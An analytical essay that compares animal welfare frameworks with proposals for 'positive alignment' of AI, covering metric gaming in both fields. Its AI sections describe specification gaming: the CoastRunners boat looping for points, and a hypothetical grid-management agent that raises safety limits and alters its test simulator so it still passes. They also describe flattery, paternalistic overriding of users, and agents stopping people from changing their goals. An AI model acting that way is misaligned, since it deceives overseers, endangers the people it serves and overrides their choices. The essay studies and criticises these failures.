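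Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) exposed the close confinement of animals on intensive farms. According to *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern* (2016), the book prompted the British government to set up an inquiry under Professor Roger Brambell. His committee concluded in 1965 that a confined animal should have room to stand up, lie down, turn round, stretch its limbs and groom all parts of its body. Brambell's list passes the dead man test because a dead animal can do none of these things.

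John Webster, who joined the government's advisory committee on farm animals in 1979, thought the list left out most welfare problems. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, recalls proposing a broader set of freedoms, which the committee's successor, the Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC), went on to revise. The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993) pairs each freedom with what a farmer should provide:

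| Freedom | Provision |
|---|---|
| From thirst, hunger and malnutrition | Fresh water and a healthy diet |
| From discomfort | Shelter and somewhere comfortable to rest |
| From pain, injury or disease | Prevention, or quick diagnosis and treatment |
| To express normal behaviour | Space, facilities and company of the same species |
| From fear and distress | Conditions that avoid mental suffering |

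Four of the five freedoms require only the absence of something bad. A hen that nobody breeds never feels thirst, pain or fear, and a dead hen no longer feels them. A deeply sedated hen doesn't feel them either, although someone has to feed her to prevent malnutrition. Only the freedom to express normal behaviour counts against all three cases.

Webster came to doubt the freedom to express normal behaviour. He asks whether normal behaviour includes unlimited mating or harming other animals, and suggests "freedom of choice" instead. The new wording still requires the animal to be alive, since a dead animal cannot choose.

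The council called the freedoms ideal states and wanted people to improve welfare "within the proper constraints of an efficient livestock industry". Such an industry needs animals, so the council never meant anyone to eliminate suffering by emptying farms.

Removal is a more realistic temptation with individual animals. Suppose 25 cows in a herd of 100 are lame. Curing 15 of them lowers the rate of lameness to 10 per cent. Slaughtering the same 15 leaves 10 lame cows out of 85, or about 12 per cent. An inspector who sees only the rate can hardly tell whether the farmer cured the cows or slaughtered them.

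### Why a living animal has to feel thirst

Mellor (2016), in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, argues that no living animal can be entirely free of feelings such as thirst, hunger and pain. Thirst makes an animal look for water, hunger makes it look for food, and pain makes it pull away from whatever is injuring it. Each feeling has to be unpleasant, or the animal would not act urgently enough to survive. Thirst and hunger fade once the animal has drunk or eaten, then return when its body needs more. A farmer can therefore neutralise thirst for a while but can't eliminate it. Mellor's list of these "survival-critical" feelings also includes breathlessness, nausea, dizziness, debility, weakness and sickness.

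He puts fear in a second group, with frustration, loneliness and boredom, because these feelings depend mainly on how an animal perceives its surroundings. Company and a safe, varied place to live can often replace them with pleasure or interest. Some fear will remain, and a hen needs fear to make it run from a fox.

This part of Mellor's argument excuses little suffering. A hen needs to feel only enough thirst to make her walk to the drinker, and Mellor wants farmers to keep such feelings at low, tolerable levels. His stronger objection to the freedoms is that taking away hunger and pain brings an animal to a neutral state at best. Relief may be pleasant, but it soon passes. Removing pain does make an animal more willing to explore or play, if it has somewhere to do so.

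The usual measurements of animal welfare don't distinguish contentment from the mere absence of distress. Stress hormones can't fall below their resting level, so a hen in either state may give the same reading.

Mellor also complains that people usually omit the freedoms' original caveat, that animals should be "as free as possible from" each harm. Readers may then expect complete freedom and blame farm staff for failing to deliver it. Webster replies that the freedoms were always aspirations, like the Four Freedoms in Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 speech, from which they take their name. He thinks a short list that people remember will do more for animals than a complete one, and compares lengthening it to inflating the Ten Commandments into the Book of Leviticus. But he concedes Mellor's strongest point, that the freedoms leave out positive welfare.

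### Grading pleasure as well as harm

Mellor and a colleague, Reid, had devised an alternative in 1994, the Five Domains model, to assess harm to animals in research. New Zealand's regulations have required its use for that purpose since 1997.

*The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) describes the current version of the model. The first four domains are nutrition, physical environment, health and the animal's behavioural interactions with its surroundings, other animals and people. An assessor gathers evidence in each of these domains and infers what the animal is likely to feel. The fifth domain, mental state, combines those feelings.

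The original model graded only harm, on a scale that now runs from A (none) to E (very severe). The 2015 version also graded good experiences, from 0 to +++. To grade these, the assessor first checks whether an animal has opportunities to do things it finds rewarding, and then whether it uses them, so a dust bath that no hen enters does not raise the grade. Finally, the assessor cautiously judges how much the animal enjoys the opportunities it uses.

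The model has no numerical scores, because Mellor and colleagues think numbers would make such judgements look more precise than they can be. It also has no overall score for quality of life, since nobody can determine how much each feeling matters relative to the others.

### A healthy hen in a barren cage

A laying hen in a battery cage, a small wire cage with no nest, perch or litter, can have plenty of feed and water, and good veterinary care can keep her free of disease.

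Under the Five Freedoms, a hen in a battery cage does well on thirst, hunger, malnutrition and disease. Her freedom from discomfort is doubtful, because a wire floor is a poor place to rest. Her freedom from injury is doubtful too. The Farm Animal Welfare Council reported in 1993 that hens' bones often broke around the time of slaughter, because workers handled the birds roughly and lack of exercise in battery cages had weakened their bones.

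The hen clearly lacks the freedom to express normal behaviour. Experiments had shown that hens about to lay have a "relatively inelastic" demand for a nest, which means they keep working for one even when it takes more effort. The frustration of having no nest might also count as distress, but the freedoms don't require an inspector to look for it.

The Five Domains do. An assessor might give her these grades, which are invented for illustration:

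| Domain | Evidence | Harm | Good experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Enough food, but always the same | B | 0 |
| Physical environment | Wire floor, no comfortable resting place | C | 0 |
| Health | No disease, but weak bones | B | 0 |
| Behavioural interactions | No nest, nothing to explore, no room to flap | D | 0 |

She would then feel discomfort, frustration and boredom, with few or no positive experiences to offset them. The assessor would need evidence from the hen herself to confirm this. *Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) explains that a missing resource, such as a nest, indicates only a possible problem. If the hen paces before laying, the assessor can infer first that the cage is thwarting her and then that she feels frustrated.

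Letting hens out of cages can also harm them. In 1993 the council wanted urgent research into reducing aggression among hens in colony systems, where they live in larger groups. Suppose a colony hen gets a C for harm because other hens peck her, and ++ for nesting and foraging. An inspector who counted only wounds would prefer the cage, but the second scale shows the nesting and foraging that a caged hen misses.

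A hen that nobody bred would get A, the best grade, for harm and 0, the worst, for good experience throughout. The model provides no way to rank her against the colony hen because it has no rule for weighing harm against good experience.

### A life worth living

The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009) proposed a standard that weighs good against bad. Under it, every farm animal should have "a life worth living", and a growing number should have "a good life". *Is a life worth living a concept worth having?* credits the first idea to Stephen Clarke and Michael Reiss.

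*A life worth living?* (2010), a review of the council's report by the animal welfare organisation UFAW, quotes the definition. An animal's good experiences must outweigh its bad ones over its lifetime. Any pain or lasting harm must also be "necessary, proportionate and minimal", and the farmer must meet the animal's needs and some of its wants, meaning things that improve its life but that it could survive without.

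An animal that falls short has a life not worth living and, in the council's words, "would be literally better off dead". The farmer should promptly either improve its life or kill it humanely. The council's example is a meat chicken that goes lame at two to four weeks old and dies because it can't reach the water. Such a bird spends about half its six-week life in pain.

Killing that chicken early would probably be kind. But either killing or curing it would satisfy the rule, and killing a chicken usually costs a farmer less than curing it.

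An empty farm also meets the minimum standard, because it has no animals whose lives fall short, but it does not help with the second aim, which needs animals that live well. The government's summary of the 2009 report describes that aim as an increasing *number* of animals with a good life, while the website of the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, as the council later became, refers to an increasing *proportion*. Either figure can rise without giving any existing hen a better life. If 20 hens out of 100 have a good life, removing 50 of the others doubles the proportion to 40 per cent, and doubling the size of the farm without improving it doubles the number to 40.

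A caged hen's life fails the higher standard, since the council found it hard to imagine how a barren battery cage could ever provide a good life. It probably fails the lower standard too, because Mellor thinks that farmers who fully obeyed some early welfare codes for caged hens could at best have raised the birds' welfare to just below the neutral point.

Webster doubts that anyone can weigh the good in an animal's life against the bad, for example by saying how much friendly company makes up for a dairy cow's chronic lameness. He thinks people should treat the lameness whatever else is going well for her. The council's definition partly meets this objection, because it forbids unnecessary pain even in a life that is good on balance. His other objection, that people decide whether the animal's life is worth living, is harder to answer. An insensitive farmer may decide that a lame cow's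 life has worth as long as she gives milk.

### Whether a painless death is a harm

A life can have a positive balance and still be short. If a hen's good experiences outweigh her bad ones by 2 points a week, her total is 20 after 10 weeks and 200 after 100 weeks. Both lives would pass this part of the council's test. FAWC's *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* acknowledges that its definition of welfare places no explicit moral value on a longer life, and that people disagree about whether it should.

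Many welfare scientists think only experience matters. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* (2020) states their view that an animal can be harmed only until it irreversibly loses consciousness. According to *Animal Business* (2021), Webster and others hold that a painless and unexpected death does not reduce welfare, because the animal no longer exists to have any.

*Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* (2020) argues that even painless slaughter would damage an animal's welfare. The argument uses the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between harms, which cause bad experiences, and deprivations, which take away the chance of good ones. If welfare includes pleasure and covers a whole lifetime, killing a hen with 90 good weeks ahead of her reduces her welfare by depriving her of those weeks.

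Supporters of the first view can reply that a dead hen misses nothing. Many of them also accept that a living animal can have poor welfare without suffering if it has no good experiences. These positions are consistent, because only a living hen can have poor welfare. But if good experiences matter in their own right, it is hard to see why losing 90 weeks of them wouldn't matter.

FAWC reports a widely held middle position that farm animals lose very little by dying early because they can't imagine the future as humans can. That inability may explain why a hen doesn't dread slaughter, but it doesn't show that she loses little, because she can enjoy next week without imagining it now.

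The deprivation view blocks only some kinds of removal. It allows a farmer to kill the lame chicken, whose future holds mostly pain, or to never breed a hen, since nobody exists to be deprived. Some of its supporters also think the loss can be offset. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* (2024) explains that classical utilitarians regard the lost welfare as a loss to the world, not to the animal. An equally happy hen could then replace the one killed, which is the replacement argument that *Killing in the Name of 3R?* (2024) associates with Peter Singer.

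The dispute affects how researchers justify experiments. If a harm assessment counts only suffering, painlessly killing every animal at the end of a study adds nothing to the total. *How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy* (2026) criticises this omission in a case study of animal research in Switzerland.

### Measuring a good life, and advertising one

Researchers were still settling what positive welfare means in 2025, when Rault, Bateson and colleagues published an agreed definition in *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare*. Measuring it is harder. *Fuzzy Logic-Based Decision Support for Dairy Cattle Welfare Integrating Different Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the field has no generally accepted welfare indicator and no information on how much different aspects of welfare matter.

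Experts often prefer to measure what people provide for animals. In *Selection of Animal Welfare Indicators for Primates in Rescue Centres* (2025), a panel judged 62 possible indicators for a detailed inspection. It accepted 20 of the 30 that concerned resources and management, but only 8 of the 32 based on the animals. The study suggests the experts found resources quicker to check and more objective. An inspector can confirm in seconds that a cage contains a toy, but needs much longer to find out whether a monkey enjoys it.

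*Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* (2023) criticises the model on related grounds. Littlewood and colleagues list the objections: feelings are hard to infer from what an assessor can observe, and the grades are subjective and hard to combine. They accept that some of these are real challenges for the whole field and recommend that assessors report their evidence and how confident they are in it. They add that the objections don't apply to people who use the model only to plan care, which is true, but only because a plan for care doesn't include any claim about how the animals feel.

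Advertising can easily blur that difference. At least 56 organisations and companies have adopted the Five Domains, but Littlewood and colleagues report that many organisations cite the model in policies or publicity without using it to assess animals or set standards of care. HuffPost's *Is "A Life Worth Living" a "Good Life?"* similarly complains that "a good life" can serve as a "feel good" phrase for people who intend to keep using animals. Negative goals can sell products too, as they did in the RSPCA's Freedom Food scheme, but an inspector can check a claim that hens have no untreated injuries more easily than a claim that they are happy. FAWC recognised the risk of misleading marketing in 2009 and asked for independent audits and verified marketing claims.

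Littlewood and colleagues propose pairing everything a farmer provides with the experience it should produce, then assessing the animals to see whether they have that experience. They also rename the "Appropriate Behaviour" provision "Appropriate Choices", because an animal can behave normally without having real control over its life. A recent review they cite found that most experiments reported better welfare in animals that could choose, although the experiments were few and covered a narrow range of species.

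## Giving AI positive goals instead

Animal welfare scientists responded to the limits of the Five Freedoms by grading good experiences as well as harms. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) proposes a similar change for AI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want, and the paper calls most of it so far "negative" because it concentrates on preventing harm. The paper argues that developers should also build systems that help people flourish. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity.

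A positive goal gives an agent a reason to do something, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its designers intended. For example, the Tetris program that paused the game forever had a positive goal.

### Behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe"

Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI safety with the history of psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on diagnosing and treating mental illness. They made progress, but a test for depression can't show what makes a life good. Positive psychologists later began to study well-being, purpose and character strengths, and some studies found that their methods also reduced psychiatric symptoms.

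They hope for a similar benefit in AI. Developers now tackle flattery, distraction and confident errors one at a time, sometimes after they have caused harm. A model trained to serve people's deeper interests might avoid all of these without a separate penalty for each. The comparison is suggestive, but the paper reports no experiment testing it on AI.

In their second argument, they describe all the ways a model could behave as a landscape. Safety training pushes the model away from bad regions, such as malicious answers and manipulation. It leaves a large area where behaviour is only "not-unsafe", and gives the model no reason to prefer one part of that area to another. A tutor that patiently explains fractions and one that refuses to discuss them are both in this area. They tie for the same reason that a peaceful playground ties with a vacant lot. A positive goal would give the model a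 reason to prefer one over the other.

Laukkonen and colleagues say that positive alignment complements safety work and does not replace it, and their definition requires systems to remain safe and cooperative. They also grant that people can agree on what a model should not do without agreeing on what a good life is. Popper claimed the same advantage for the negative approach in politics.

In *Import AI 457*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) welcomes the question of what to aim for once systems are safe. But he finds some of the paper's criticisms of safety work "a bit weak" and possibly uncharitable. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's authors.) He doesn't say which ones, but the paper's picture of current training is too negative. Companies already reward chatbots for being helpful, as OpenAI did when it multiplied helpfulness by safety. Laukkonen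 and colleagues also describe Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's published rules for its models as rich in positive alignment.

One of their complaints counts against positive goals. They point out that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a model trained to satisfy users can work against their interests. Satisfying users is a positive goal, and a model that pursues it by flattering people exploits the fact that the goal doesn't require truth.

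### Training and testing for growth

Developers already filter toxic text out of training data. Laukkonen and colleagues would also add more desirable text, such as constructive discussion and ethical writing from many cultures, and create artificial examples where such text is scarce. Later in training, they would replace a single score with separate rewards for traits such as honesty and helpfulness. Records of very long interactions would help the model learn when to disagree with a user and when to step back. The model would also remember the user's long-term goals, so that it could give them more weight than a passing impulse.

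They propose new tests for these positive goals. For example, developers have often wanted models to decline sensitive political questions, which avoids bias by avoiding the subject. A positive test would measure whether the model presents opposing views fairly, so a model that declined to answer would fail. Tests of moral reasoning would examine how a model weighs considerations instead of comparing its verdict with a single right answer.

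Their most ambitious tests would measure the user instead of the model. Suppose two students use different AI tutors for a term and both hand in perfect homework. In an exam without the tutors, one scores 75 and the other 40. Both made zero homework errors, so only the exam shows that the second student was relying on the tutor instead of learning. Laukkonen and colleagues want long studies of this kind, which would also track changes in loneliness, independence and resilience.

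They also suggest looking for early signs, such as whether users feel more competent and more in control, because long studies are slow. Those signs could mislead, since the student with the perfect homework may feel competent until the exam. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year, US$3.6 million project that may provide more evidence. The project is about designing AI for long-term well-being and not just short-term satisfaction.

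### A score for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, an attempt to score models on seven dimensions of flourishing: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The benchmark came from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith groups.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 70 per cent of them have a fixed right answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The others ask for advice, and language models acting as experts grade the replies. Harmful replies and replies that avoid the question both get the minimum score. The null solution of refusing every question would therefore get the lowest possible score.

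The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root. Suppose a model scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh. Its ordinary average is 78.6, but its geometric mean is

(90⁶ × 10)^(1/7) ≈ 65.8.

If the seventh score were 0, the geometric mean would be 0 too, however high the other scores were. A model therefore can't easily make up for terrible health advice with excellent financial advice, whereas a government can offset press censorship with better phone networks on the Positive Peace Index.

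Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models once each. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and the average was 60. No model reached the target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Most models scored highest on finances, and all of them scored lowest on faith. o3 scored 88 on finances and 43 on faith.

The low scores for faith partly reflect a choice about how to define flourishing. The other six dimensions come from work by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than as one of its main components. Gloo and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, added faith as a seventh. Without it, o3 would score about 78.

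With a geometric mean, developers also gain most by improving a model's weakest score. Ten more points for faith would add about 2.2 points to o3's total, while ten more for finances would add only 1.1. o3 answered 74 per cent of the factual questions about religion correctly, but its advice on faith scored only 43. A developer training a model to do well on the benchmark would therefore have a strong reason to change how the model talks to people about faith, whether or not those people wanted the change.

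The graders also seem lenient. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 23 per cent of the factual health questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Yet its health advice scored 88, close to o3's 92. The factual questions lowered its overall health score to 54, which revealed the problem, but the advice score alone would not have shown it.

A model can raise part of each score by leaving things out. For example, if a reply about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family, the relationships grader scores it too. The benchmark averages these extra scores over only the replies that the grader marks as relevant. Suppose a model brings up faith in ten replies about other subjects, and nine score 20 each and one scores 60, for an average of 24. If the model stopped mentioning faith in the nine weaker replies, the average would rise to 60, much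 as expelling pupils improved the school's average.

These faults matter little while the benchmark is used only to compare models roughly. They would matter more if developers trained models to raise the score, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes making flourishing metrics a criterion of success for AI. As Laukkonen and colleagues point out, the benchmark also grades single replies without following anyone to find out whether they flourish.

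### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of a positive goal, which involved an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

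The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Without needing to finish the race, it still scored 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

This resembles the survival bias of agents that kept an episode going to collect more reward. The boat's behaviour was degenerate even though the boat was extremely active, so someone who worried only about agents that do nothing would have missed the problem.

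OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from recordings of people playing, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's attempts, or the agent could learn from many racing games that the goal is usually to finish. Each of these methods supplies the part of the goal missing from the score, but none is certain to work. For example, an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

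### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that incomplete goals fail in this way under fairly general conditions. Their model has three parts:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
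3. The agent's goal includes some of these attributes but not all, and its score always rises with more of the ones included.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could reduce it slightly without lowering its score, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes. That would raise its score, so it could not have settled there.

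They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the goal includes only revenue and engagement. With some invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute, this happens:

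| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first because revenue and engagement are still scarce. After the midway point, the total value falls and ends below where it started, but the score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

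The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. By the second theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the designer can't avoid the loss by choosing different attributes for the goal if the goal still omits at least one.

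The proofs apply whether the goal sounds positive or negative. "Minimise playground fights" can be written in the model as "maximise safety", and the agent will then sacrifice outdoor play because the goal omits it. An agent told to maximise outdoor play will sacrifice lessons instead. This strongly supports the objection that the real fault of elimination objectives is incompleteness. But the choice of goal still determines what the agent sacrifices. An agent told to reduce fights may get rid of the pupils, while one told to increase outdoor play must keep some because it needs them to play.

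That last example also shows a limit of the model, which assumes that everything people value competes for resources. In practice, some valued things depend on others. A school that wants more outdoor play has a reason to keep its pupils healthy even if health isn't part of its goal, because sick children stay indoors. But this protects pupils' health only while it is useful for play, so it would not protect a child who could never play outdoors.

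One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the agent leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits, so that a higher score means a better world. Impact measures attempt this, but it is difficult to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. The designer checks the world at regular intervals and tells the agent to pursue whatever would currently add the most value for the resources used. In the table, that means revenue and engagement at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, none deserves priority, and the designer can stop at a total of 20, the highest that the resources allow. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

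The agent must also not waste resources. A wasteful agent might wreck the community's well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could intervene. A designer who cared only about avoiding the worst case would do best to switch the agent off immediately, with no gain or loss. Avoiding the worst case is also an elimination objective, and switching the agent off is its null solution.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

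A designer might hope to write a goal so detailed that it leaves out nothing important. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates how much detail that would take if the agent were extremely capable and the goal judged only outcomes. In simplified form, the number of bits of information that the goal must contain about human preferences is at least

D ÷ p.

D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer has to divide D by p because they don't know, when writing the goal, which outcomes will be possible, so the goal must allow for many alternatives. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, D is about 10 bits. If any given outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the goal then needs about 10 million bits. For a realistic coding agent, the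 paper suggests the goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, with terabytes for each.

The theorem assumes that how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. Human preferences are far more regular. The short description "everyone is dead" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. A second version of the theorem lets an agent generalise among similar outcomes, but not from one group of outcomes to another. The paper leaves richer kinds of generalisation to future work. The true requirement could therefore be much smaller.

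The paper's practical example is more persuasive than its numbers. A coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its goal is to keep outages low and pass regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

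A less capable agent would be safer, since altering a simulator unnoticed takes skill. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a limited amount of optimisation does better than none even when the goal is crude, as happened with the recommendation system up to the midway point. It also suggests letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of this. They call writing flourishing into a fixed reward "an exercise in incomplete contracting", because no contract can provide for every future event. They want people to keep revising what models aim for, so the theorems about fixed goals don't apply directly to their proposal. But the protection comes from revising the goal rather than from making it positive, so developers who revised a safety goal as often would get much of the same protection.

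### Whose idea of flourishing

Positive goals create a problem that a ban on helping with bombs mostly avoids. A company that trains a model to help people flourish has to decide what flourishing is, and may then override people's choices for their own good. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn of this paternalism.

Suppose a user tells an AI tutor that they want to learn French, and a month later asks it to write a French essay that is due the next morning. The tutor might insist on coaching them through it instead. According to the paper, whether this is guidance or an imposition depends on who set the goal. The user has agreed to the coaching if they asked the tutor to hold them to their plan, but not if the tutor's company decided that students ought to learn. The paper leaves open when a model may resist a user's wishes without such an agreement, and who is responsible if its judgement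 is wrong.

Its main safeguard is to spread the decisions widely. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that safety rules can perhaps tolerate some central control, but that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They imagine a market in which users choose the values that guide their model. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, while someone else downloads a module that favours free speech. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) also thinks that averting catastrophe is not enough, and argues for a pragmatic utopianism based on humility.

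A market would make it harder for one company to impose its values on everyone, but it would bring back the problem of flattery. If people prefer flattery to honest feedback, many will choose a module that flatters them. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some users will want a model that simply follows instructions. Choice also does less for people whose module is chosen by someone else, such as the child whose parent bought the homeschooling package.

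A positive goal may even aim to benefit beings other than humans. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. This would be the replacement argument with AIs as the replacements. Laukkonen and colleagues are not proposing this, since they aim at human and ecological flourishing and require systems to stay safe. They expect, however, that the welfare of artificial minds may eventually have to count too, and any goal that adds up welfare would then need a rule to protect the people already alive.

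Safety rules aren't neutral either. As the paper points out, a model that refuses to help build a bomb but helps a factory farm run more efficiently reflects a position on the treatment of animals. But a user who is refused still wants the same thing and can look for it elsewhere. A model that guides someone for years may change what they want, so their gratitude for the guidance would be weak evidence that it was right.
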